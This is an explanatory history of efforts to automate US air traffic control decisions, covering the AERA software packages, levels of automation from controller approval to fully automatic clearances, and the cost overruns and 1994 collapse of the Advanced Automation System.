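# Why attempts to automate whole air traffic control systems failed, and what they show about giving AI agents control

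## What does an air traffic controller do, and what would automating the whole job mean?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps them moving in a workable order, on the ground and in the air. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it. In 1980, the FAA's towers, at 435 airports, handled about 180,000 takeoffs and landings a day, according to *Airport and Air Traffic Control System* (1982). The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, wrote that report as the FAA was planning to modernize the system.

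From the 1970s to the 1990s, planners in the United States and Europe proposed software that would take over most of a controller's decisions. The best documented attempt, in the United States, combined Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), a concept for automating those decisions, with the Advanced Automation System (AAS), a program to replace the underlying computers. AAS collapsed in 1994, and the full-automation stage of AERA never entered service. Following one flight is the easiest way to see what the software would have had to take over.

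### One flight, Chicago to New York

OTA traces an airline flight from O'Hare to La Guardia. Airlines fly under instrument flight rules, which means the pilot follows instructions from the ground and controllers separate the flight from others under the same rules.

At the gate, the pilot confirms altitude, speed, route and flight time with the O'Hare tower and gets a clearance, which is an authorization or instruction about any of these. A ground controller then directs the aircraft to the runway, mostly deciding who goes next and who may cross a runway between two landings. Another tower controller checks the radar, looks out of the window and clears the takeoff. *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council's study of the human side of the job, describes steady pressure on the tower from departing crews who want to be first in line and arriving crews who want to reach the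 gate. Controllers can refuse, for example by not accepting an arriving aircraft until the runway is sure to be clear.

About a mile from the takeoff point, the flight passes to a departure controller in a radar room that handles traffic within roughly 40 miles of the airport. Nearly all of this traffic is climbing or descending. Controllers give departures a safe path out and merge arrivals from several directions into a single, evenly spaced line. This merging is called sequencing, and controllers do it by adjusting each aircraft's speed, heading and altitude, sometimes fitting another aircraft into a gap.

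Thirty miles later, the flight enters the airspace of Chicago Center, one of 20 en route centers that cover the continental United States. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, blocks that one controller or a small team handles. One controller handles the flight as it climbs to about 23,000 feet, and a second takes over above that. The aircraft levels off at 33,000 feet, crosses Cleveland Center's sectors and descends through New York Center's. An approach controller on Long Island lines it up for landing, a controller in the La Guardia tower takes over about six miles from the runway, and a ground controller directs it to a gate. By then, controllers have handed off the flight at least ten times.

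Each of these changes, called a handoff, follows a fixed procedure. The receiving controller agrees to take the aircraft, the pilot switches radio frequency and calls the new controller, and the first controller gives up responsibility only after that. This is safe but takes time. One frequency can serve about a dozen aircraft, so sectors have to shrink as traffic grows, and OTA notes that beyond some point the extra handoffs get in the way of controlling the traffic. Hiring more controllers and giving each a smaller sector therefore stops working eventually, which is partly why planners turned to automation.

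In the en route sectors, a controller's central task is to keep aircraft separated. The controller looks for conflicts, meaning predicted losses of the minimum distance between two aircraft, and removes them by turning, climbing, descending or slowing one of the pair. The usual sideways minimum below 60,000 feet is five nautical miles, which the FAA's *Radar Separation* reduces to three under certain conditions at lower altitudes. Aircraft closer than that must have enough height between them. In the 1980s this meant 1,000 feet at lower altitudes and 2,000 feet from 29,000 feet up; the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) gives 1,000 feet for approved aircraft up to 41,000. Two jets meeting head-on at 480 knots each cover five nautical miles in about nineteen seconds, so the controller has to see the conflict minutes earlier.

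Aircraft cruising at a constant altitude rarely cause trouble. According to OTA, the difficulty arises in the sectors around major airports, where aircraft climb and descend through each other's altitudes and the en route controller may also have to hold traffic back until the airport can take it.

Controllers also deal with whatever does not fit the plan. They steer flights around thunderstorms and decide whether to grant pilots' requests for shortcuts. By the early 1980s many aircraft could navigate directly between any two points, but controllers allowed this only where the direct path did not interfere with traffic on the established airways. A pilot may be unable to follow an instruction, or may follow it wrongly. The National Research Council says every controller must be ready for equipment failure, weather emergencies and pilots who do not comply, and that a good response protects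 safety even if it disrupts efficiency for a while. Such events take up a small part of a shift, but they are the hardest part to write rules for in advance.

Flow management works above the level of single sectors, matching total traffic to what airspace and airports can handle. A central facility in Washington compared the day's weather with the expected flights and made a national plan that held aircraft on the ground at their departure airports instead of letting them circle at their destinations. After the controllers' union went on strike in August 1981 and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers, the FAA used flow management to keep the system running by limiting traffic to what the remaining staff could safely handle.

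### The equipment of the early 1980s

*Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System*, the equipment chapter of OTA's assessment, describes the tools of a controller in an en route center. The main computer was the IBM 9020, built from modified IBM 360 components whose technology dated from 1962. It processed flight plans, matched them to radar returns and drove the displays. Most of the position data came from transponders, onboard devices that answer a radar pulse with an identity code and, on suitably equipped aircraft, an altitude. The controller therefore saw a labeled symbol for each flight.

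Controllers kept a paper flight strip for each aircraft beside the screen. They wrote their instructions on the strips, arranged them in order, and tilted a strip to remind themselves that the flight needed attention later. The computer had no record of these reminders. Controllers gave instructions by voice radio, on a frequency that every pilot in the sector could hear. By listening to this "party line", pilots also learned about the traffic around them.

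The 9020 system could also project radar tracks a short way ahead and warn of a conflict that the controller might have missed, but it did not propose a remedy. The computers processed information for the controllers, who made all the control decisions.

The backups were cruder. If the 9020 failed, a second system still showed a fairly clean radar picture, but without call signs or routes. Controllers tipped their screens from vertical to horizontal and slid plastic markers across the glass to track which target was which. OTA concludes that centers kept staffing for the previous generation's workload because their fallback was that generation's manual procedure. The number of controllers per aircraft had hardly changed, although the computers had made the work easier.

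### Ten levels of automation

"Automated" can describe anything from a better display to a machine that nobody can overrule. The standard way of sorting this out goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Attempts to divide up the controller's job by degrees are older still. TRW's *Automation Applications in an Advanced Air Traffic Management System*, which the engineering company completed in December 1973, allocated tasks to people and machines at five successive levels. Sheridan's later version has ten, which the National Research Council applied to air traffic control:

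| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
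| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only when its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts entirely alone and ignores the human |

Suppose two airliners are converging at 33,000 feet and will lose separation in eight minutes. At level 4, the computer displays one resolution (a maneuver that removes the conflict), such as a ten-degree right turn for one of them, and the controller decides whether to give that instruction. At level 5, called approval mode, the computer displays the same suggestion and sends the turn to the cockpit once the controller presses a key. At level 6, called veto mode, the computer sends the turn after perhaps thirty seconds unless the controller stops it. At level 7, the computer sends the turn at once and notifies the controller on screen afterwards. Level 7 and all higher levels are automatic mode.

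In practice, some of these levels differ only slightly. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) notes that a controller can carry out a level 4 suggestion either by speaking the clearance or by relaying it with a single keystroke over data link, which is digital messaging between ground computers and aircraft. With the keystroke, level 4 is hard to tell from level 5. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is larger, because at level 6 the system can act even if the controller is busy with something else or hasn't noticed.

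The scale also applies to each function separately. An automatic handoff has predictable consequences and carries little risk, while a clearance carries more because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong. In its 1998 study, the National Research Council therefore accepted high levels of automation for low-risk tasks, but recommended going no further than suggesting an action (level 4) for riskier and less certain ones. It also rated the automation of information gathering on a separate scale. This distinction fits the centers of 1980, which had automated much of their information gathering but almost none of their decisions.

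AERA would have automated much more. As OTA describes the concept, computers would produce a conflict-free clearance for each aircraft in the airspace they managed, send it, check that the aircraft followed it and revise it when necessary. Controllers would oversee the equipment and deal with exceptions and emergencies. On Sheridan's scale, that is around level 7 for routine separation. OTA added that AERA implied equally extensive automation in the terminal areas and in flow management. Automating "the whole job" therefore meant automating the routine decisions along the entire path from O'Hare to La Guardia, while controllers would still deal with the thunderstorm, the failed radio and the confused pilot. Critics of automation doubted from the start that the routine work could be separated so neatly from the rest.

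### Replacing the computers and automating the judgment

AERA was a set of applications to run on the AAS platform, as two FAA documents from 1983 show. Zellweger (1983), in *Advanced Automation System (AAS) Transition Strategy*, defined AAS as all the automation equipment that air traffic control required. Lipps and Swedish (1983), in *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages*, defined AERA as a series of new or enhanced software functions for en route control.

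Nelson (2024), in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, remembers it the same way. Gary Nelson worked on both between 1984 and 1993 at MITRE, the federally funded research corporation that developed AERA with the FAA. AERA began before AAS took shape. MITRE published an operational concept for it in May 1979, and *The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981), written for the FAA, followed in March 1981. The FAA brought AERA and AAS together in the NAS Plan, its December 1981 plan for modernizing the whole National Airspace System.

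AERA needed far more computing capacity than the 9020s had. The FAA needed new computers even if they never made any decisions, because some centers were already running at the limit of the old ones.

Later accounts often merge the computer replacement with the plan for full automation. IFATCA's *Back To The Future*, a look back by the international federation of controllers' associations, presents the replacement of the 9020s as the ideal opening for a fully automated system and tells both as one story under the name AERA 3, the last stage of the automation concept. This is a fair description of the planners' ambition, but it misleads as an explanation of the failure, because a project to replace computers can run out of money or time without anyone learning whether the software planned for them would have made good decisions.

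### What counts as failure

A project counts as a failure here if its sponsors canceled it, cut it down to much less than they had set out to build, delivered it years late, or ended it before anyone had tested the part that mattered most. A project can fail in more than one of these ways, but each is evidence for something different. Sponsors may cancel a project because of cost, management or politics. When they shrink one, the functions that survive may show what controllers were willing to use. Lateness is some evidence of how hard the system was to build, but little evidence of how well it would have worked. If nobody tested the decision-making software in service, the fact that it never arrived isn't evidence for or against it.

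Nelson writes that he has discussed the program with others involved and found no clear consensus on what went wrong. He worked on the analysis that found the benefits of AAS exceeded its costs, so his view that the cancellation was a loss deserves some caution.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1973 | The FAA's en route computer system, built on the IBM 9020, becomes operational (Nelson's date; OTA gives 1974 for the computer) |
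| May 1979 | MITRE publishes an operational concept for AERA |
| March 1981 | The FAA issues *The AERA Concept* |
| August 1981 | Controllers strike; the government dismisses more than 11,000 |
| December 1981 | The NAS Plan brings the new computers and AERA into one program |
| 1989 | By this year newer "Host" computers have replaced the 9020s as an interim step, doing the same work |
| February 1991 | The FAA replaces the NAS Plan with a Capital Investment Plan |
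| 1994 | AAS collapses |

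## How was software supposed to take over the controller's decisions?

Planners spent most of the 1970s working out how much of the controller's job to automate. Their main worry was cost, because air traffic control needed more controllers whenever traffic grew, and forecasts showed traffic growing for the rest of the century.

### The proposals of the early 1970s

The US Department of Transportation commissioned several studies of what it called the Advanced Air Traffic Management System, intended for about 1995. In the study that sorted tasks into five levels of automation, TRW studied how much automation was desirable and what staff and computers it would need. Its engineers split the job into 265 tasks, and 27 raters with backgrounds such as systems engineering, human factors and air traffic control scored how closely each task matched the things machines do well. To keep the raters'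 general opinions about automation out of the scores, TRW did not ask them outright whether a machine should do a task.

The study recommended automating 179 of the 256 tasks in its final count, or 70 percent. This fell between the level at which machines make routine decisions and the level at which they also handle routine messages to pilots, but was closer to the first. People would keep every emergency task. The engineers estimated that the system would need about 16,700 staff in 1995, compared with about 24,700 in 1972 and a forecast of 35,000 for 1982. Even so, people would spend 60 percent of their working time on tasks that automation created or left to them, such as reading displays, typing in data and coordinating with each other.

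These figures are less informative about safety because TRW held safety and effectiveness nearly constant and let cost vary. It therefore estimated how many people a safe automated system would need, assuming engineers could build one.

*Cost Comparisons of Advanced Air Traffic Management Systems* (Dreyfuss, Boren and colleagues, 1973), a study from the policy research organization RAND, compared a centralized system based on satellites, a decentralized one based on radar, and the FAA's existing ten-year plan. It recommended introducing an automated system as soon as the technology allowed, with more emphasis on timing than on a particular level of automation. The case for automating quickly depended on how many aircraft each controller could handle, with or without automation, which the study found was the largest source of uncertainty about cost.

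Not all of the department's studies proposed an entirely new system. MITRE's *An Advanced Air Traffic Management Concept* proposed to meet the demand expected in 1995 by extending the system that the FAA was already upgrading. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Advanced Air Traffic Management System Study* (1975) brought together the department's plans for the late 1980s and beyond. AERA later took the approach of extending the existing system.

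### AERA came before the strike

AERA predates the controllers' strike of August 1981, although it is often described as the government's response to it. MITRE's concept came out in 1979, and the FAA's paper by Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis is dated March 24, 1981, more than four months before the strike. The paper cites MITRE studies of controller productivity from 1971 and 1976. The confusion may have started because the NAS Plan came out four months after the strike.

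Traffic fell after the strike, and so did the number of computer outages. *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* attributes the drop in outages partly to the lighter traffic. Once traffic returned, some centers' computers would be near their limit again. The strike's continuing effects also made long-term planning harder. Losing most of the workforce may have made a labor-saving system more attractive to politicians, but the FAA had already published the labor-saving argument before the strike.

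Besides saving labor, Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis wanted automation to remove standing rules that kept streams of traffic apart whether or not any aircraft were about to meet. Flights from New York to Washington, for example, had been limited to 16,000 or 17,000 feet when 24,000 to 26,000 would have suited them better, and they burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel as a result. On one restricted airway in the Northeast, they calculated, unrestricted flights would come into potential conflict with higher traffic only 1 percent of the time. Controllers applied a blanket rule because they couldn't coordinate each flight individually, even though the airspace had room. Software that identified the potential conflicts in advance would let the other flights climb.

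The FAA had recently cut the fuel penalty in this example to about 3 percent without any new automation, by changing its procedures to let these flights reach 20,000 or 21,000 feet.

### Six packages

In the FAA's September 1983 description of AERA, Lipps and Swedish divided the system into six packages. They wanted each one to be complete enough that the FAA could stop there if it had to. They had considered introducing full automation in one step, which would have given the designers more freedom. But problems might still appear in the field after heavy testing, and going back to the old system would then be very difficult.

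An example with two airliners shows what each package would have changed. Both are flying at 480 knots at 33,000 feet, aircraft A heading east and aircraft B north. Their paths cross at a right angle about fifteen minutes ahead, and B will reach the crossing twenty seconds before A. If nobody acts, they will pass 1.9 nautical miles apart, less than the required five.

| Package | What the computer does about A and B | What the controller still does |
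|---|---|---|
| AERA 1.01 | Predicts the conflict and tests changes that the controller proposes | Works out a resolution, gives the clearance by radio and types it in |
| AERA 1.02 | Also reminds the controller when a planned altitude change is due | The same, with less to remember |
| AERA 2.01 | Suggests kinds of maneuver | Picks one, fills in the numbers and gives the clearance |
| AERA 2.02 | Lists several complete resolutions and sends the chosen one by data link | Picks, edits or rejects, and approves the transmission |
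| AERA 2.03 | Proposes one resolution and, once approved, sends it after a set delay | Approves the resolution, then can speed up, hold or veto the clearance |
| AERA 3 | Picks a resolution and sends it | Monitors, and intervenes if necessary |

### AERA 1: finding the conflict

Everything in AERA depended on predicting each aircraft's trajectory, meaning its position in three dimensions at each moment along its route. The computer would build this prediction from the flight plan, performance data for the type of aircraft, and forecasts of wind and temperature, then keep checking it against radar. If an aircraft was ahead of or behind schedule, the software would correct its estimate of the aircraft's speed and recalculate the rest of the trajectory. If an aircraft strayed sideways or left its altitude, the software would alert the controller, who had to get the aircraft back on its path.

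The conflict probe, software that looks for conflicts minutes ahead, would run whenever a trajectory was created or changed. A coarse filter would first rule out aircraft that would come nowhere near A. A finer test would then check the remaining pairs against the separation minimum and find the conflict between A and B. The FAA's existing conflict alert used only radar tracks and looked only two minutes ahead. It assumed that aircraft would keep going in the same direction, so it gave false alarms when one was about to turn. The new probe would use the planned route and look at least twenty minutes ahead.

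The earlier a controller is warned of a conflict, the smaller the change needed to resolve it. The controller could fix this conflict by slowing A by about 17 knots with fifteen minutes left, but would have to slow it by about 50 knots with five minutes left.

But a conflict predicted that far ahead may never happen, because the wind or the aircraft's performance may differ from the forecast. Lipps and Swedish therefore split warnings into two kinds. An advisory conflict was for information, so the controller could wait to see whether it went away. A priority conflict needed prompt action, and the software would upgrade an advisory conflict to priority as its predicted time got closer.

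Controllers could also use the probe to try out ideas. If a controller was thinking of moving A up to 37,000 feet, they could enter this in AERA 1.01 as a trial plan, and the computer would report whether it removed the conflict with B and whether it caused another one. The controller still had to think of the climb.

The software also made an existing duty more important. Controllers were already expected to update the flight plan whenever they gave a new clearance, but now the conflict predictions would depend on it. If a controller turned B and forgot to enter the change, the probe would keep testing a path that B was no longer flying. Lipps and Swedish called this data entry critical, but hadn't decided whether the probe should keep using a trajectory when there was evidence that it was wrong. They also hadn't decided who should get the warning if A was in one sector, B in another and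 the predicted conflict in a third.

AERA 1.02 would have moved more of the controller's plan into the computer. A controller who wanted an aircraft to climb in six minutes could have entered the climb immediately, and the computer would have shown a reminder when it was due. Controllers would no longer have needed to tilt a paper strip as a reminder, and the computer could have accounted for the planned climb when predicting other conflicts. AERA 1.02 would also have tested routes against moving areas of bad weather and looked for congestion beyond the range of the conflict probe.

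It would also have checked metering advice for conflicts. Metering means delaying flights on the way so that they reach a given point at set times, usually to avoid a queue at the airport. The older metering software could recommend slowing an aircraft without checking whether this would put it in another aircraft's way. Even with the check, controllers had to look for conflicts that the probe couldn't detect, such as those involving an aircraft that had left its planned path or a private pilot flying outside the control system.

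### AERA 2: proposing what to do

In AERA 2.01, the computer would start to suggest resolutions, but only in outline. Lipps and Swedish give "climb aircraft A" and "turn aircraft A behind aircraft B" as examples. If the controller chose the climb and entered 37,000 feet, the computer would work out when the climb had to start, then test the result. If the controller accepted it, the computer would add the climb to A's trajectory and display a reminder at the right moment. The controller would then give the pilot the clearance, as before.

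AERA 2.02 would also have filled in the numbers. The software would pick a type of maneuver from a ranked set of rules, add it to the trajectory and run the conflict probe on the result. It would keep the maneuver if this removed the conflict and caused no new one that mattered. A less likely conflict half an hour away might be acceptable if the maneuver removed a nearer and more certain one. If the maneuver failed, the software would try another, such as a right turn instead of a left, and continue until it had perhaps three or four that worked.

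The controller could pick one of these options, change it, or ignore them all. Once the controller approved the message, data link would carry it to the cockpit, and the computer would update A's trajectory when the pilot acknowledged it. In this approval mode, the FAA offered several options because it assumed controllers were better than the software at choosing among them. It expected to learn enough from this stage for the software to choose in the next, so the case for each package depended partly on controllers having used the previous one.

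AERA 2.03 would show only the resolution that the software rated best for the traffic as a whole. Lipps and Swedish explain the difference with an example like this one. Suppose aircraft A will conflict with B and then, further along, with C. Software that looks at one conflict at a time might move B, which seems easier, and then have to move A or C later. Software that looks at both conflicts would resolve them with one change to A's altitude. The controller could ask why the software had picked this resolution, or enter a different one and see how the two compared on fuel and delay.

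The controller would agree in two steps. First, they would approve the resolution itself. Later, when the clearance was due, the computer would display it and start a timer, whose length Lipps and Swedish left open. In this arrangement, called veto mode, the clearance would go to the aircraft if the controller did nothing before the time ran out. The controller could also send the clearance at once, cancel it, or put it on hold. During a hold, the climb would stay in A's predicted trajectory, so if the controller held the clearance for too long without amending the flight plan, the computer would start sending alerts that A was not where it should be.

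Veto mode covered all planned clearances, including those for metering, and AERA 2.02 had already begun to put metering plans into the trajectory without asking the controller. Taken literally, this means that a metering clearance could reach a pilot in AERA 2.03 without a controller having pressed a key to approve it. The description isn't quite consistent, because it also presents the end of explicit approval for metering as new in AERA 3. Either way, some functions were automated sooner than others, so the six packages were not the even steps they appear to be in a table.

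AERA 2.03 would also handle aircraft that did not follow instructions. In one of Lipps and Swedish's examples, a flight cleared to slow from 490 to 400 knots stops slowing at 440. The software detects this and suggests a remedy, which may be as simple as repeating the instruction.

### AERA 3: acting without approval

In AERA 3, the computer would find the conflict between A and B, choose the climb, add it to A's trajectory, send the clearance when it was due, and handle the pilot's acknowledgment. It would notify the controller of the conflict and again when it sent the clearance, but the controller would not have to respond to either notice. A separate program, using radar and short-range predictions, would serve as a backup and could also send instructions directly to aircraft.

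Lipps and Swedish call the controller in this system "an optional member of the control loop", but the controller could change or override the plan at any time and kept ultimate responsibility for it. That meant the controller had to be able to follow what the computer was doing, and Lipps and Swedish wrote that they didn't yet know how much detail this would take. Being able to override the software didn't guarantee that a controller would notice a bad clearance in time to stop it.

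The planners also considered what would happen if the computers failed. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis suggested that the system could keep producing backup clearances and store them at neighboring centers and radar sites. If a center went down, these sites would send the clearances to the aircraft, and traffic would thin out automatically until controllers could handle it with whatever equipment still worked. But OTA warned that controllers would have difficulty running the system by hand without adequate automated support.

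The AERA 1 packages were fairly specific, and MITRE had written algorithms for them, but the later packages were much less specific. Lipps and Swedish described their document as a line of development to pursue rather than a blueprint, and wrote that full automation might never be completely achieved. They thought AERA 3 might itself arrive in several steps.

Paul Neumann of the FAA described the state of the AERA program at a workshop in October 1985, in a talk published in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986). AERA 1 was by then part of the specification for AAS, with some functions that a group of controllers had asked for. The FAA was still writing the specification for AERA 2, and Neumann expected its automatic resolutions to be a great challenge to build. AERA 3 was in early research, and Neumann said it "functionally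 is undefined", although MITRE had produced a document titled *AERA 3 Functional Design and Performance Description* two years earlier, in September 1983.

### Planning for many aircraft at once

AERA 3 had to choose maneuvers for many aircraft together, because moving one aircraft can put it in the way of another. In 1989, W. P. Niedringhaus described a planning function for doing this, called the maneuver option manager. It expressed the separation requirements as linear constraints, which are inequalities where the unknowns are only added, subtracted or multiplied by fixed numbers. Computers can solve large sets of these quickly.

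Separation doesn't look linear at first. The distance between two aircraft involves squares and a square root, and an aircraft may pass on either side of another but not through the middle. A simplified version of the crossing at 33,000 feet shows the way around this. When two aircraft fly at the same speed *v* on paths that cross at a right angle, and one reaches the crossing point a time *T* after the other, the closest they come is

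*vT* / √2.

At 480 knots, which is eight nautical miles a minute, keeping them five miles apart requires a gap of at least 53 seconds. A is currently due 20 seconds after B. Let *a* and *b* be the delays, in seconds, that the planner gives to A and B, for example by sending them on a slightly longer path. If A is to pass behind B, the requirement is

20 + *a* − *b* ≥ 53, or *a* − *b* ≥ 33.

This requirement is linear. Delaying A by 33 seconds and leaving B alone meets it with the least total delay. If B is to pass behind A instead, the requirement becomes *b* − *a* ≥ 73, and the solution with the least total delay is to delay B by 73 seconds.

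Now suppose that another aircraft, D, crosses A's route further along, also at a right angle and at the same speed. It's due 60 seconds after A, so the two are safely separated. Delaying A by 33 seconds would cut the gap to 27 and create a conflict. If D is to stay behind A and its own delay is *d*, the planner has to add

60 + *d* − *a* ≥ 53, or *d* ≥ *a* − 7.

The best plan with this order is to delay A by 33 seconds and D by 26, for a total of 59. Delaying B by 73 seconds would leave D on time, but the total delay would be longer. A planner that handled A and B before D could find the same plan here, but in heavier traffic it could easily commit to a bad one.

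The hard part is choosing which aircraft goes first. Each order gives a set of linear constraints that a computer can solve, but every pair of aircraft in potential conflict doubles the number of possible orders, so ten pairs can produce up to 1,024. A planner therefore needs a way to choose which orders to try. The calculation also assumes the predicted times are correct, and a twenty-second error in A's arrival would use up more than a third of the 53-second gap.

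### What the FAA expected to gain

In 1982, *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* reported estimates that more direct routes would save US domestic airlines about 3 percent of their fuel, worth $250 million a year. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis estimated that a saving of this size could raise airline profits by 30 percent. The paper also reported estimates that an en route controller might be able to handle twice as many aircraft, and that the government would save about $300 million a year in operating costs, in 1979 dollars.

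Safety was another argument for automation. Controllers' mistakes, such as forgetting something or coordinating badly, caused about 60 percent of the cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed. OTA thought well-designed software could prevent a major part of these errors, or at least catch them.

The $300 million comes from a short calculation. Running the en route centers cost $375 million in 1979. The planners multiplied this by 1.6 to allow for the growth in traffic before AERA came into service, and then took half of the result as the saving:

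$375 million × 1.6 × 50 percent = $300 million.

The 50 percent saving follows from the doubled productivity, since centers would need half as many controllers if each could handle twice as many aircraft. It therefore depends on a productivity estimate that OTA called preliminary. The calculation also halves the entire cost of running the centers, which presumably included more than controllers' pay. The saving is measured against a projected future cost of $600 million. Compared with what the government spent in 1979, the centers would have cost $75 million less while handling 60 percent more traffic.

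Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis concluded in 1981 that the benefits of AERA were substantially larger than its costs. A year later, OTA reported that no one had yet published detailed estimates of what the equipment would cost the government or what airlines and private owners would have to spend on their aircraft. It expected engineers to need five to ten years to define the system in detail and another five to eight to install it.

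The benefits also differed between packages. Lipps and Swedish expected AERA 1 to provide most of the benefits to airlines and other users, and in 1985 Neumann credited it with the 3 percent fuel saving. This makes sense, because a controller who can see conflicts twenty minutes ahead can already approve more direct routes. Most of what the airlines had been promised therefore depended on better prediction, with controllers still making the decisions. The labor savings were supposed to come from AERA 2 and AERA 3, so the government's $300 million depended on software taking over many of those decisions.

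## Why did the Advanced Automation System collapse?

The Advanced Automation System, on which AERA was to run, was meant to replace the hardware and software in towers, en route centers and the radar rooms near airports, and to let the FAA merge more than 200 centers and radar rooms into 23 locations. In 1983 the FAA expected to spend $2.5 billion and finish in 1996, according to *Air Traffic Control* (1998), testimony by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. By mid-1994 the FAA had spent slightly more than that and finished one of the program's five segments.

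### The contest and the contract

In 1984 the FAA hired IBM and Hughes Aircraft to design competing versions of the system. Each company was to analyze the requirements thoroughly, document a detailed design and take it through formal reviews, so that the FAA would know what it was buying before it ordered. The contest lasted four years. GAO's *Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Automation System Investment* (1988), testimony given shortly before the contract award, criticized the FAA for not fully analyzing or properly comparing the alternatives.

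IBM won the contract on July 25, 1988. *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, values the contract at $3.5 billion, including $1.9 billion for options that the FAA could take up later. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1990) gives $3.6 billion. The FAA now expected the whole program, including supporting work, to cost $4.8 billion and finish in 1998.

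Hughes protested, and IBM had to stop work on August 10. A federal appeals board upheld the award on October 28, and IBM started again in November. The delay was about three months by GAO's dates, though an article in the trade magazine Baseline puts it at a year.

The contract divided the system into five segments:

| Segment | Purpose | First site due |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral Adapter Module Replacement Item (PAMRI) | Connect the en route centers' computers to radars, weather processors and other outside systems | – |
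| Initial Sector Suite System (ISSS) | Give en route controllers new workstations, with color displays and a new network | January 1994 |
| Terminal Advanced Automation System (TAAS) | Do the same for the radar rooms near airports | June 1995 |
| Tower Control Computer Complex (TCCC) | Give tower controllers new workstations | June 1995 |
| Area Control Computer Complex (ACCC) | Replace the main computers in the en route centers and run AERA | July 1996 |

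The later segments would reuse the workstations, network and software from ISSS, so a delay to the workstations would delay nearly everything else. AERA was in the last segment. Steve Zaidman, who later ran acquisitions at the FAA, told Baseline, "The benefits of AAS came at the very end." The FAA would therefore have to spend most of the money before airlines saw most of the benefits.

### How the schedule slipped

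In July 1989, eight months after IBM resumed work, a joint task force of FAA and IBM staff reported that the ISSS software was at least ten months late. The delay had grown to 13 months by October and to 19 months by December 1990, when the FAA reset the schedule. In November 1992 the FAA added another 14 months because of problems with the software.

The table shows how the estimates changed. The 1994 figures come from a task force the FAA set up to review the program, and the date is the one the task force thought most likely.

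| Date of estimate | Cost of the program | First ISSS site |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | $2.5 billion | 1990 |
| July 1988 | $4.8 billion | January 1994 |
| December 1990 | – | August 1995 |
| November 1992 | – | October 1996 |
| Late 1993 | $5.9 billion | October 1996 |
| March 1994 | $6.5 to $7.3 billion | June 1998 |

Other accounts give slightly different upper figures for the 1994 estimates. The DOT Office of Inspector General puts the cost at up to $7 billion, and GAO puts it at up to $7.6 billion, with completion as late as 2003.

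Congress kept funding the program through most of this. Appropriations peaked at $514 million in fiscal 1991, and more than three quarters of the money came in fiscal 1990 or later, after the FAA and IBM knew that ISSS was late.

The FAA tried to regain control in early 1993 by making the program director report straight to the head of the agency and stationing a team at IBM to settle technical problems as they came up. It also agreed with IBM on five informal test checkpoints, but IBM could evidently pass these while still a long way from the system it had promised. *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee that April, describes the fourth checkpoint, in which IBM had to run the software for 25 hours on 62 consoles and kept it going for 49. The contract called for 210 consoles running continuously. IBM also had almost 2,100 open trouble reports on ISSS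 in March 1994, and had classed about 800 of them as emergency, test-critical or high priority. The FAA's program manager thought only 400 needed fixing before formal testing.

In late 1993 the FAA announced that the program would cost another $1.2 billion. David Hinson, FAA Administrator since August, ordered a full review on December 13. IBM then sold the division that was building the system to Loral, a defense electronics company, effective March 1, 1994. Two days later the FAA announced new managers for the program and suspended ACCC. In April, the Los Angeles Times' *Upgrade of Air Traffic Control System Stuck in Holding Pattern* reported that Transportation Secretary Federico Peña had called the situation "appalling and unacceptable". Hinson told Congress that month that canceling the whole program was an option, though he wanted to finish it.

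Hinson chose a middle course on June 3, 1994. He ended ACCC and TAAS, reduced the number of towers that would get TCCC, and announced a review of the ISSS software, according to FAA's *A Historical Perspective*. IBM's sale of the division to Loral can't explain much of the failure, since the program was already almost three years late by then, though FAA officials later said the sale had caused confusion.

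### What survived, and what it cost

The DOT Office of Inspector General estimated what the FAA had spent on each segment under the contract, and how much of that it could still use:

| Segment | What happened to it | Spent (millions) | Salvaged (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMRI | Completed, and running in all en route centers by 1993 | $95 | $95 |
| ISSS | Scaled back, and renamed Display System Replacement in 1995 | $806 | $337 |
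| TAAS | Canceled in 1994; the FAA bought a different terminal system | $397 | $21 |
| TCCC | Scaled back in 1994, abandoned in 1997 | $96 | $4 |
| ACCC | Canceled in 1994 | $29 | $0 |

Laboratories and smaller items bring the total to $1.5 billion spent and about $500 million salvaged.

The program gave the FAA PAMRI, and about 40 percent of the software written for ISSS went into the replacement for ISSS, although popular accounts sometimes say the program delivered nothing. Hinson canceled AAS in June 1994, although Nelson remembers it as Congress's decision. Congress held hearings and had earlier refused to pay for a first production run of ISSS consoles. The FAA never terminated the whole contract. It rewrote the contract with Loral in April 1995, and Lockheed Martin, which bought Loral's business in 1996, was still working under it in 1998.

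The figures for the loss are easy to confuse because two different sums are both $1.5 billion. The FAA paid IBM and its successors $1.5 billion under the contract, and the auditors thought about $1 billion of that was wasted. The loss on the entire program was also $1.5 billion, out of a total cost of $2.6 billion that included the design contest, support contractors and work on the en route centers. Neither $1.5 billion figure includes the salaries of FAA staff. The $7 billion in some accounts was a forecast of what finishing the system would cost, and the FAA never spent it.

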